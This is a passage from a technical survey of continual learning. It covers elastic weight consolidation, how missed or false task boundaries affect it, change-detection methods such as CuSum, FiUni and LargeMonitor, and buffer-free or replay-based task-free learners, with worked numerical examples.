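Lin, Shao and colleagues compared TPL with 17 other methods, all starting from the same pretrained image model. Over five task sequences made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, TPL averaged 76.2% accuracy and HAT 63.6%. Training on all the data at once averaged 81.3%. Without the pretrained model, TPL scored 57.5% and HAT 39.5%.

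TPL needs stored examples. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gupta, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) describes BUILD, a method that stores none and got similar results to a replay-based method. BUILD trains a separate output layer for each task and picks the task at test time by using each layer to score how familiar the image is. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the best version of BUILD scored 73.5%, and the best version of the replay-based method 71.8%. With twenty tasks the replay-based method was ahead, by 70.3% to 69.0%. Gupta and colleagues tried 16 ways of scoring familiarity on the same trained network, and with ten tasks BUILD's accuracy ranged from 57.0% to 73.5% depending on which they used.

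Replay with a small buffer can still fail badly when the network has no good way to identify the task. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a class-incremental test on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, in which accuracy on the first two classes fell from 98.7% to 18.5% by the end of the fifth task. Part of such a fall comes from a harder test rather than forgetting, because the network chooses between two classes at first and among ten at the end. Lin, Shao and colleagues consider the usual measure of forgetting unsuitable for class-incremental learning.

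### Protecting weights at a boundary

Elastic weight consolidation shows what a boundary does for a learner during training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it as a way to slow down learning on the weights that matter for old tasks. After training on task A, the network trains on task B with the loss

loss on B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

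Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ measures how important the weight was for task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

Fᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix. To calculate it, the algorithm runs task A's data through the trained network and averages the squared gradients for that weight. Achille and colleagues used the sum of the diagonal entries over all the weights to track critical periods.

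In the earlier two-weight example, task A's loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² and task B's is ½(w₁ + w₂)², and training on A moves the weights to (1, 0). Near a minimum, F equals the second derivative of the loss, so it is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, which task A does not use. The penalty holds w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ free, so training on B reaches (1, −1) and solves both tasks. Without the penalty, the weights ended at (0.5, −0.5), with a loss of 0.125 on A.

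Protecting all the weights equally would not work as well. With λ = 1 and the same penalty on both weights, training on B ends at about (0.67, −0.33), which solves neither task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar result with a network that learned several versions of the handwritten digits, each with its pixels rearranged differently. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new version properly. Elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting and still let the network learn the new version.

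How F is calculated also affects the results. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that widely used software adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. If two images give derivatives of 2 and −2, their squares average 4, but the square of their sum is 0. On CIFAR-10 in five tasks, with task labels, the exact calculation gave 84.9%, the batched one 83.4% and no protection 69.5%. Even with labels, protection based on F does not always work well. In a test with two CIFAR-10 tasks, *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that it was among the methods that forgot most and that it scored 89% on the new task, compared with 96.4% for ordinary training.

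### Missed and false boundaries

Elastic weight consolidation has to store θ* and calculate F between the end of the old task and the start of the new one, so it needs a signal that marks the boundary. Calculating F also takes another pass through some of the old task's data, which may no longer be available in a stream.

If the algorithm misses the boundary, it stores nothing and adds no penalty. In the two-weight example, training on B then ends at (0.5, −0.5), the same as without the method. If the signal comes late, after training on B, the algorithm stores (0.5, −0.5) as the weights to protect and calculates F from B's data. The penalty then keeps the network close to weights that have already forgotten part of task A.

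A false signal in the middle of a task does a different kind of harm, because it can stop training short of the optimum. Suppose a weight w has the loss ½(w − 1)², and a false boundary occurs when w has reached 0.5. With F = 1 and λ = 1, the new loss is ½(w − 1)² + ½(w − 0.5)², which is lowest at w = 0.75 instead of 1, although the data never changed. A second false boundary at 0.75 adds another penalty centered there, so the weight stays at 0.75. When a new task does arrive, both penalties resist changes to the weight, even though they protect nothing useful.

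In classifiers, a false boundary early in training may do even more harm. Achille and colleagues found that the total Fisher information peaks early, so a half-trained network can have larger values of F than a finished one.

Penalties also accumulate at real boundaries. *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026) trained networks to recognise hand gestures from the electrical activity of muscles, with each new person as a new task. A value of λ tuned on 6 people did not suit the full sequence of 27, because a fixed λ makes the network more rigid as the number of tasks grows. When λ was far too large, the network seemed to remember well only because its weights had stopped changing. False boundaries would make the network rigid sooner.

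Other methods also rely on boundaries.

| Method | What happens at a boundary |
|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | The algorithm stores the weights and calculates F |
| Memory Aware Synapses | It updates each weight's importance, based on how strongly the weight affects the outputs |
| Learning without Forgetting | It copies the network, and the copy's answers become targets for later training |
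| Generative replay | It copies both the classifier and the network that imitates old data |
| PackNet | It removes the less useful weights, freezes the rest and frees the space for later tasks |

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) describes how Learning without Forgetting and generative replay copy the network. These methods need to know when the task changes, because a copy made too late already contains the forgetting it was meant to prevent. PackNet and HAT also need a task label, since they set aside different weights or units for each task.

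A system can sometimes infer task labels. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on ten Atari games, returning to each game repeatedly, and scored each from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With plain training, the total score never reached 1 out of 10 because the agent could not retain more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned several, using a model that inferred the current game from the agent's observations. Giving it the true label improved its performance only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, and the agent also had a separate memory of recent play and a few reserved weights for each game. Tasks that resemble one another or blend together would be harder to identify, so detecting task boundaries is a separate research problem.

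### Learning with neither kind of help

A task-free learner receives the correct answer for each training example but no task labels or boundaries. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, adapted Memory Aware Synapses to this setting. They had to decide when to update the importance of each weight, which data to use for the update and how to combine it with earlier ones, all of which a task boundary normally determines.

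Task boundaries can be unknown or undefined. If a stream switches abruptly from cats to dogs without any signal, a boundary exists and the learner could try to find it. If the share of dogs instead rises from 0% to 100% over thousands of images, no single point is the boundary. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (2018) uses these terms and covers both cases, during training and testing.

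Some researchers use "task-free" more loosely, for any stream that changes gradually. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias do so and show that such a stream can still be tested in all three scenarios, including with a task label. Under the stricter definition, a task-free learner faces only domain-incremental or class-incremental tests. Task-free training with class-incremental tests is the hardest combination, because the learner has to choose among all the classes and has no signal for when to protect old ones.

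A benchmark can help the learner even without task labels or boundaries. Van de Ven and Tolias chose the strength of the weight penalty by searching over several values. If such a search covers the whole task sequence, the chosen value reflects tasks the learner has not yet trained on.

### Agents that cannot start again

For agents that learn by acting, removing labels and boundaries still leaves other help in place. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, propose a stricter setting with three conditions, none of which implies the others:

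- **Task-free.** The agent receives no task labels or boundaries from outside. A person may still give it an instruction, as long as the instruction describes a goal and does not reveal how the designer divided up the tasks.
- **Non-episodic.** The agent has one uninterrupted lifetime. Nobody returns it to a starting state or undoes the effects of its actions.
- **Online.** The agent keeps learning while it acts, so that new evidence can change what it does later.

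Resets help an agent by letting it practise the same situation many times, rescuing it from its mistakes and sometimes signalling that something has changed. But if a hidden reset restores a resource the agent has used up, the agent may draw the wrong conclusion about how its world works.

Few experiments meet all three conditions. As Meinert and colleagues recount, an agent called 3RL infers its current task from recent states, actions and rewards, so it acts without a task label. But its training keeps separate stores of data for current and old tasks, which requires knowing when the task changes, and its environments reset as usual. Anand and Precup came closer with an agent called PT-DQN, which learned in a single uninterrupted run while the rewards for different objects changed on a schedule the agent was not given.

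Without a label, an agent can also fail at an old task that it has not forgotten, because the same observation may call for one action under one goal and the opposite action under another. Meinert and colleagues describe a method by Kessler and colleagues that keeps a separate output layer for each goal and uses the agent's rewards to work out which goal applies. The agent will score badly on a task it can still do if it picks the wrong layer.

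## Finding task boundaries in a continuous stream

Methods such as elastic weight consolidation act at task boundaries, so a learner that isn't told where the boundaries are could try to find them in the data. But many streams can reasonably be divided into tasks in more than one way.

### One stream, several divisions

Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that a stream has no tasks until someone divides it into them. Moving about, running and extending a leg are all reasonable descriptions of the same behaviour, and each gives different boundaries. In a benchmark, the researcher sets the boundaries explicitly, for instance by putting two digit classes in each task, whereas the tasks in a natural stream are usually a description that a researcher adds afterwards.

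To measure the effect of the cut, Korte and colleagues trained a student network to imitate a teacher network, as Lee and colleagues had done. The teacher's weights moved along a smooth path, so the right answers slowly changed while the inputs kept coming from the same distribution. The researchers fixed the teacher at 5, 10 or 50 evenly spaced points on the path and treated each point as a task. The student always received 10,000 examples in total, so each task had 2,000, 1,000 or 200. It made ten passes through each task before starting the next, and the researchers measured its error on every task at the end.

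When the path was divided into more tasks, the student ended with larger errors on the parts of the path least like the last task and smaller errors on the parts most like it, even if it had trained on those much earlier. With 50 tasks, reversing their order also reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling them removed any link between a task's place on the path and how well the student retained it. Errors also grew when the teacher travelled further. The paper reports these results as curves averaged over five starting networks, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

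In this experiment, the cut set the points at which the researchers measured the student. It also changed what the student trained on, because a student with five tasks never received the answers the teacher gave between those points.

Where the task boundaries are placed can also change measured forgetting without affecting training. Suppose a stream alternates between photographs taken by day and by night, in the order day, night, day, night. The network always scores 90% on the kind it has just trained on and 50% on the other kind. If each stretch is a task, accuracy on the first and third tasks falls from 90% to 50% by the end, while accuracy on the second returns to 90%. Average forgetting over these three tasks is (40 + 0 + 40) / 3, or about 27 points. If each day and the following night form one task, the network scores 70% on the first task both just after training on it and at the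 end, so forgetting is zero. The final average accuracy is 70% either way.

### Network traffic in 9-, 30- and 44-day tasks

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested on real data how the way a stream is cut into tasks affects the results. They used 40 weeks of traffic from 100 internet addresses at a Czech provider. A small transformer predicted the average duration of connections in the next ten minutes from two days of measurements. The researchers cut the same stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, giving about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is two days more than a whole number of weeks, so that the boundaries fall on the days of the week in a similar way under every cut.

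The table groups the results by task length. Error is the mean squared error multiplied by 1,000. Lower errors are better, so Filat and colleagues reversed the subtractions in the usual formulas for backward transfer and forgetting. Negative backward transfer and positive forgetting still mean the network got worse on earlier tasks.

| Task length | Method | Average error | Backward transfer | Forgetting |
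|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Plain training | 12.58 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 9 days | Replay | 13.04 | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| 9 days | Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| 9 days | Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 30 days | Plain training | 10.58 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 30 days | Replay | 10.88 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| 30 days | Elastic weight consolidation | 10.77 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
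| 30 days | Learning without Forgetting | 10.52 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 44 days | Plain training | 30.38 | −5.65 | 5.71 |
| 44 days | Replay | 30.88 | −1.95 | 2.15 |
| 44 days | Elastic weight consolidation | 26.95 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| 44 days | Learning without Forgetting | 27.04 | 0.62 | −0.54 |

Elastic weight consolidation had the highest error of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Plain training went from almost the best to the second worst. It forgot very little with 9-day and 30-day tasks but far more than any other method with 44-day tasks, so a researcher who tried only those two shorter lengths might conclude that this stream needs no protection against forgetting.

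Comparisons between window lengths are less reliable than comparisons between methods at the same length. Filat and colleagues divided each task's target values by the largest value in that task's training data, so the same error can count for more at one window length than at another. This scaling cannot explain why the ranking of the methods changed. Small gaps, such as 26.95 against 27.04, may still be noise.

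The researchers also proposed a way to compare cuts before training any network. For each cut, they measure how much the data differ between neighbouring tasks and between tasks further apart, then compare these differences across cuts. By this measure, the 30-day and 44-day cuts were the most alike, with a distance of 0.75, and the 9-day and 44-day cuts were the least alike, at 1.19. But the errors differed most between the 30-day and 44-day cuts, so the measure did not predict the results here.

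A related test moves each boundary at random by up to a day. A small move can change the results if a boundary lies next to a sudden change in the data, or if it splits a short burst of traffic between two tasks. The 9-day cut was the most sensitive (0.12) and the 44-day cut the least (0.06). A cut can therefore be stable and still give very different results from other cuts.

Published benchmarks often don't fully specify how to divide the data into tasks. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 of them and found that researchers use CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task. Many studies also randomize the grouping of classes and the order of tasks for each run. Two studies that report results on the same benchmark may therefore have used different task sequences.

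### The delay in detecting an abrupt change

Some streams contain a clear boundary, with every example coming from one distribution before it and from another after it. Suppose a detector is given both distributions but not the time of the change. A very sensitive detector raises the alarm soon after the change but also raises many false alarms.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out this trade-off. Let γ be the average number of examples between false alarms when nothing changes. For large γ, the shortest average delay that any detector can achieve is approximately

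delay ≈ ln γ / KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one. It is the average, over examples from the new distribution, of ln(f_new(x) / f_old(x)), where f_new(x) and f_old(x) are the probabilities of example x under the new and old distributions. The delay is the worst case over when the change happens and what data come before it.

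Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe a procedure called CuSum (cumulative sum) that achieves this minimum. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

1. For each example, add ln(f_new(x) / f_old(x)) to the total.
2. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. If the total reaches ln γ, raise the alarm.

Before the change, most examples are more likely under the old distribution, so the total stays near zero. After the change, the total rises by KL per example on average, so it reaches the alarm level after about ln γ / KL examples.

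If measurements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and their mean moves from 0 to δ, each example x adds δx − δ²/2 to the total, and the KL divergence is δ²/2. With γ = 10,000, ln γ is 9.21.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | KL | Average delay with γ = 10,000 | Average delay with γ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 111 |
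| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 | 2,760 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay by only half, because the formula uses the logarithm of γ. The size of the shift matters much more, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the delay 25 times longer. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a shift of 0.1 that a person cannot see in the data. In that single run, a different test, which assumes a known probability of change at each moment, took about 500 examples to detect the shift. That delay is not directly comparable with the formula's because the tests limit false alarms in different ways.

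The network trains on the new data throughout the delay. With batches of ten, 74 examples give about seven gradient steps. In the earlier one-weight example, task A's loss is lowest at 1 and task B's at −1, and each step on B removes 40% of the remaining distance to B's optimum. Seven steps take the weight from 1 to about −0.94. If elastic weight consolidation then saved the current weight as the one to protect for task A, it would save −0.94.

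A learner could reduce this damage by saving copies of its weights at regular intervals. The last time the CuSum total was zero estimates when the change happened, so the learner could return to a copy saved before then. It would lose whatever it had learned since that copy, and it would need some saved old data to calculate which weights mattered.

### What makes real streams harder

Lorden's formula assumes that the detector has both the old and new distributions. A real learner has to estimate the old one from past examples, and it cannot estimate the new one before the new data arrive. A distribution over photographs would also have to cover thousands of pixel values at once. Practical detectors therefore monitor something simpler, such as the network's loss or a summary of its activations, and they miss any change that doesn't affect this signal.

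A network's loss falls and its representations shift during training even when the data distribution stays the same, so a boundary detector that uses these signals has to separate the effects of training from the effects of new data.

Gradual change is also a problem for a detector that compares new examples with recent ones, because the recent ones are drifting too. Suppose the mean of a measurement rises by 0.0001 standard deviations with every example, and the detector compares each example with the average of the previous 512. That average lags about 256 examples behind, so the gap stays at about 0.026 standard deviations. By Lorden's formula, with γ = 10,000, a shift of this size takes about 28,000 examples to detect, by which time the mean has moved by 2.8 standard deviations. Comparing new examples with a fixed old sample would detect the drift much sooner, but the position of the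 boundary would then depend on which sample the designer chose.

Old tasks can also return. An alarm indicates that the data have changed, but not whether the learner has seen similar data before. If a car's camera records rain for a second time and the learner treats it as a new task, the learner may use up spare capacity on something it already does well. To recognise a returning task, the learner needs a stored description of each earlier one.

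The right answers can also change while the inputs look the same. The inputs in Korte and colleagues' experiment always came from one distribution, so their KL divergence was zero and no detector that uses only inputs could find a boundary. In the gardening game, too, the right answer for the same tree differed between gardens. Detecting such a change requires information about the answers, which the loss provides.

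### Plateaus and peaks in the loss

Aljundi and colleagues used the loss to decide when to update the importance of each weight in Memory Aware Synapses. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the losses from the last five training steps.
2. When the mean and the variance of these losses both fall below set thresholds, treat this as a plateau. Update the importance of the weights, and record the mean and standard deviation of the five losses.
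3. Make no further update until the loss peaks, meaning that the recent mean rises above the recorded mean plus one recorded standard deviation.
4. After the peak, wait for the next plateau and update again.

For example, if a plateau has a mean loss of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the next update can happen only after the recent mean loss rises above 0.24.

This procedure partly avoids the detection delay because it protects the weights at the plateau, while the network is doing well, before the data change again. But if the data change before the loss settles, the network never reaches a plateau on that task, so the procedure never protects it. The procedure also doesn't protect progress made after the first plateau, since it needs a peak in the loss before it can update again.

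False peaks are also likely. If the losses were independent and normally distributed, the mean of five losses would exceed the peak level about 1.3% of the time with no change in the data. Aljundi and colleagues limited the harm from extra updates by averaging all the importance estimates so far, because adding them up would have produced very large penalties. They estimated importance on a buffer of up to 100 examples with the highest losses, since a few consecutive examples may not represent what the network has learned. They also trained the network on this buffer.

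They tested the method on a network that learned to recognise actors from television episodes. An annotator labelled whether two sequences of faces showed the same person. On six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, ordinary training on the stream raised accuracy by 20% at first, but accuracy began to fall after the third episode. With the method, accuracy kept rising and ended level with that of a network trained once on the same data in shuffled order. A network that made many passes through shuffled data was only 8% better. On *Breaking Bad*, where the lighting and settings vary more, the method's accuracy was up to twice that of ordinary training.

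In another experiment, a simulated drone learned to avoid collisions in four corridors, one after another. With ordinary training, the network forgot the early corridors while learning the later ones, and the method reduced this forgetting. The buffer of difficult examples also improved ordinary training, so plateau detection was not the only source of the gains. The benefit was smaller when the stream was close to shuffled, and the protection sometimes slowed learning on new data.

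The detector also needs tuning. Aljundi and colleagues' supplementary material lists a mean loss threshold of 0.3 for the television experiment and 0.5 for the two robot experiments. The variance threshold was 0.1 in two experiments and 0.02 in the third. With a threshold too low for a difficult stream, the detector would never register a plateau.

### Matching batches by their gradients

*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiUni, a detector for language models. It treats two batches of text as the same task if they would change the pretrained model's weights in similar directions. Like elastic weight consolidation, it uses Fisher information, but it relies on the main directions in which the data would change a whole layer instead of a separate value for each weight.

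For each batch, FiUni takes the following steps:

1. Run the batch through the original pretrained model. For a chosen layer, record the activations that enter it and the loss gradients at its output.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the activations, and do the same for the gradients.
3. Compare these directions with those stored for each earlier group of batches. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles.
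4. If the best score is high, reuse that group's part of the model. If it is moderate, expand that part. If it is low, create a new one.

FiUni used four directions for T5-large, a medium-sized language model, with cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.7. If a batch shares three of its four directions with an earlier group and the fourth is at right angles to the group's directions, the score is 0.75 and FiUni reuses the group. If the batch shares two, the score is 0.5 and FiUni expands the group. If it shares one, the score is 0.25 and FiUni creates a new group. To reduce false alarms, FiUni reuses or creates a group only when two batches in a row give the same result.

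FiUni keeps each group's directions fixed and trains only a small table of weights that connects them. Groups with very different directions therefore interfere little. The comparison always uses the original model, so training does not shift the signal, and FiUni can recognise a returning task from the stored directions.

FiUni can still miss a change in the correct answers. The gradients depend on the answers, but FiUni multiplies each gradient by itself, so reversing a gradient's sign makes no difference. If a model assigns two answers equal probability and the correct one switches from the first to the second, the gradient reverses but the main directions stay the same.

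Han and colleagues tested FiUni on streams that joined up to 15 text datasets, and its decisions often differed from the boundaries between datasets. When the stream moved from one dataset about logical inference to another, FiUni expanded the existing group. When it moved from Yelp reviews to Amazon reviews, FiUni reused the Yelp group. In a short stream, FiUni also expanded a group partway through DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries on many topics. In a longer stream, where it had already stored many groups, it instead reused existing ones for some DBpedia batches.

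FiUni found some changes that would have been hard to detect from the loss. The loss did not rise sharply when a stream moved from Amazon reviews to Yahoo questions, or later to news articles, but FiUni created new groups at both points.

The table compares its final accuracy with that of plain sequential training, which is also given no boundaries, and with that of the best method that is given boundaries but stores no old data. The first two benchmarks consist of text-classification and question-answering datasets. The third, TRACE, includes code, mathematics and several languages, so its score combines several measures.

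| Model and benchmark | Plain sequential training | Best method given boundaries | FiUni |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, 4 datasets | 39.3 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| T5-large, 15 datasets | 4.2 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| T5-large, TRACE | 12.1 | 23.1 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 datasets | 74.9 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 datasets | 65.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE | 28.2 | 33.3 | 55.2 |

FiUni did better than the methods given task boundaries in five of the six comparisons. Han and colleagues suggest that it fell behind with T5-large on the 15 datasets because the smaller model ran out of room for new groups. The TRACE stream was also easier to divide, because each batch came from a single task, while batches in the other streams could contain examples from two datasets.

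FiUni depends on settings chosen in advance. The lower cut-off was 0.5 for T5-large and 0.6 for Llama, and the minimum wait between new groups ranged from 10 to 100 steps depending on the model and benchmark. Each check also requires an extra pass through the pretrained model.

### Monitoring with a separate model

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LargeMonitor*, separated the detector from the learner completely. LargeMonitor passes each batch of images through a large pretrained vision model whose weights never change. It then compares the batch's representations with those of recent images in a buffer, using centred kernel alignment, the measure that Ramasesh and colleagues used to compare layers. A version of CuSum adds up the drops in similarity:

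S_new = max(0, S_old + (usual similarity − current similarity) − slack)

The usual similarity is the median of recent values. The slack is half their typical distance from the median, so small fluctuations do not build up. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a set multiple of that typical distance.

Suppose the usual similarity is 0.80, the typical distance is 0.02 and the multiple is 8. The slack is then 0.01 and the alarm level is 0.16. If a new task lowers the similarity to 0.70, each batch adds 0.09 and the alarm sounds after two batches. If the similarity drops only to 0.78, each batch adds 0.01, so the alarm would sound after 17 batches. But if the buffer holds 512 images and each batch has 32, new images replace the whole buffer in 16 batches. The similarity has returned to normal by then, so the alarm never sounds.

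In experiments, the detector had more trouble with gradual changes. Yuan and colleagues scored it by cumulative regret, which increases with missed or late detections. On streams with distinct groups of classes, even the smallest vision model, with 21 million weights, achieved zero regret. On CORe50, where the same objects appear in gradually changing conditions, only the largest model, with 6.7 billion weights, did. Detection was much worse with a buffer of 64 images than with one of 512 or 1,024.

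The best alarm level also varied between datasets. With the largest model, the most sensitive setting gave a regret of 0 on a dataset of sketches but 159 on CORe50, presumably because of false alarms. The least sensitive setting gave 47 on the sketches and 1 on CORe50. Intermediate settings did reasonably well on both.

After an alarm, a second model that handles both images and text processes the images least like those in the buffer and outputs a likely cause, such as new classes, a change of style or corrupted images. The learner then adapts its training to the cause, for instance by adding fewer examples to its memory when the images are corrupted. In a ten-task test that mixed these kinds of change, LargeMonitor marked every boundary. Adapting to the diagnosed cause raised average accuracy during training from 80.5% to 82.1%, but final accuracy only from 82.1% to 82.2%.

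LargeMonitor's detector uses only images, so it cannot detect a change in the labels alone.

### Do detected boundaries have to match human ones?

Of the three detectors, only LargeMonitor has been scored against boundaries set by people. Yuan et al. counted an alarm as correct if it came close enough to a boundary in the benchmark. Aljundi et al. and Han et al. report accuracy after training, but not how often their detectors found the benchmark's boundaries.

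Accurate detection did not always improve learning much. Yuan and colleagues added LargeMonitor to MVP, an existing method for adapting a pretrained image model. When the detector found a boundary, the learner temporarily changed its number of gradient steps per batch. The table shows final accuracy on streams in which some classes appeared in more than one task.

| Stored images | Dataset | Without detected boundaries | With detected boundaries |
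|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-100 | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| None | Tiny ImageNet | 59.4% | 61.4% |
| None | ImageNet-R | 31.7% | 34.0% |
| 2,000 | CIFAR-100 | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| 2,000 | Tiny ImageNet | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 2,000 | ImageNet-R | 47.3% | 49.3% |

On ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects, the gains were about two points, but results varied by about two to four points between runs. On the other datasets, the detected boundaries made little difference once the learner stored old images. Accuracy averaged over the whole stream rose by 0.6 to 3.8 points with 2,000 stored images, so the boundaries may have helped more during training than at the end.

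FiUni shows that a mismatch can be harmless or even useful. It shared parts of the model between related datasets instead of adding a new set of weights for each one. On one stream of 15 datasets, it trained 3.6 million weights, compared with 35.4 million and 44.2 million for two methods that were given the boundaries. Only part of this reduction comes from sharing, because FiUni also trains fewer weights for each group.

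How much a mismatch matters depends on what the learner does at a boundary. If it stores a copy of its weights, detecting the boundary a few hundred examples late can do more harm than treating two similar datasets as one. If it sets aside new capacity, the boundary should separate data that need different weights. Two review datasets may then need no boundary between them, while a dataset whose correct answers change halfway through needs one at the change, even though none is marked there.

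A direct test would be to train the same learner with the benchmark's boundaries, with detected boundaries, and with the same number of boundaries placed at random. If random boundaries worked as well as detected ones, the gain would come from occasionally updating the protection against forgetting, and a learner that treats every batch the same way might not need a detector.

Results are harder to measure without agreed task boundaries. Han and colleagues report only final accuracy because forgetting and backward transfer require such boundaries. Their final accuracy also depends on a division into tasks, because they average it over the original datasets and weight each dataset equally, regardless of the groups FiUni found.

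## Learning without task boundaries

A learner that isn't told where the task boundaries are can train without detecting them. It can apply the same procedure to every batch, or choose which part of the network to use for each example, since neither method requires a special step at a boundary.

### A random sample of the past

Replay needs a rule for which old examples to keep. A learner with known boundaries could reserve the same number of slots for each task. Reservoir sampling needs only a count of the examples so far. For a buffer with M slots, it works as follows:

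1. Store the first M examples.
2. When example n arrives after that, keep it with probability M/n and otherwise discard it.
3. If the example is kept, put it in a slot chosen at random, replacing whatever was there.

After n examples, each one has probability M/n of being in the buffer, whatever order they came in. To see why, suppose this holds after n − 1 examples, so that an old example is in the buffer with probability M/(n − 1). Example n enters with probability M/n and, if it enters, takes each slot with probability 1/M, so it replaces any given stored example with probability 1/n. The old example is therefore still there with probability M/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n, which is M/n.

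With 200 slots and a stream of 10,000 photographs, each photograph has a 2% chance of being in the buffer at the end. If the stream consists of 5,000 cats and then 5,000 dogs, the buffer ends with about 100 of each. (A buffer that always replaces a random photograph with the newest one ends with almost no cats.) But rare kinds of example may be missing from the buffer. A kind with 50 photographs in the stream gets one slot on average and has a 36% chance of getting none.

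Suppose each batch contains ten new photographs and ten from the buffer. Cats make up half of each batch when the dog phase begins and a quarter by the end. Every update on dogs therefore also includes cats, which can correct for the dogs' effect on the network, as in shuffled training. But the shuffling is only partial, because the network sees at most 200 different cats during the dog phase, and training draws from each buffer slot about 25 times over 500 batches.

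Replaying a few samples is often enough to prevent forgetting. In the lecture *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, van de Ven (2026) showed that this can work on Split MNIST, and argued that it does because not forgetting something is easier than learning it.

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes a similar idea about human memory, in which the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then reinstates them in the neocortex, which learns slowly. Mixing new memories with others lets the neocortex learn the structure they share without losing what it learned before.

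### What a buffer costs

*Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that see each example once. Most of them keep a buffer of past examples and don't need task boundaries, and these usually perform best. The few that store no examples mostly need to know the task boundaries, which natural data streams lack.

A hospital may not be allowed to keep old patients' scans for training. *Task-Agnostic Continual Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification* (2026) describes a system that stores a limited number of feature vectors and replays them to train the component that chooses the task at test time. These vectors come from patients' images, so privacy rules may cover them too. The system also still receives each hospital dataset as a separate task.

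Lamers and colleagues manage the buffer in a way that could also help with rare examples. They start from averaged gradient episodic memory, a variant of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method that uses a single gradient on stored examples instead of one per task. If the new gradient conflicts with the stored examples' gradient, the method removes the conflicting part. For instance, if the stored examples' gradient is (1, 0) and the new one is (−1, 1), the corrected gradient is (0, 1), which leaves the first weight unchanged. The method adds examples to its memory when a task ends, so it requires known task boundaries.

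Lamers, Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering-based Domain-Incremental Learning*, update the memory after every batch instead. Each new example joins the cluster with the nearest centre. When a cluster is full, the algorithm removes one of its less informative members and moves the centre to the average of the remaining ones. If 200 slots are divided into 20 clusters, a kind of photograph that forms its own cluster can fill ten slots, even if reservoir sampling would give it one. The benefit depends on the clusters matching kinds of data that matter, which the procedure does not guarantee.

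### Growing a model as the data require

A network can also add capacity when the data look new. The Dirichlet process mixture is a statistical model that does this without a fixed number of components. It divides each example between the existing components and a possible new one, in proportion to

- for an existing component: the number of examples it already has × the probability it gives to this example;
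- for a new component: a constant α × the probability that an untrained component gives to this example.

Suppose two components have 600 and 300 examples, and α is 10. They give a new example probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and a new, untrained component gives it 0.001. Multiplying each probability by the component's number of examples, or by α for the new component, gives 12, 3 and 0.01. The first component takes 80% of the example and the second takes 20%. If both existing components give the example a probability of only 0.000001, the products are 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.01, so the new component takes 92%.

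Soochan Lee and colleagues (2020) used this to build a learner in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*. Each component has one network that classifies inputs and another that estimates how probable an input is. When no component explains an example well, the learner stores it in a short-term memory until it has enough such examples to train a new component. It assigns examples from a returning task to the component that already explains them, and it can split a gradual change between two components.

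The model needs no task boundaries, but its setting α plays a similar role to a detector's threshold. A high α makes the model create new components for data that an existing one could have handled, while a low α forces different tasks to share a component. The model also has to estimate the probability of whole images, which is difficult for photographs. An error in that estimate sends the example to the wrong component, both in training and at test time.

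### Choosing between adapters

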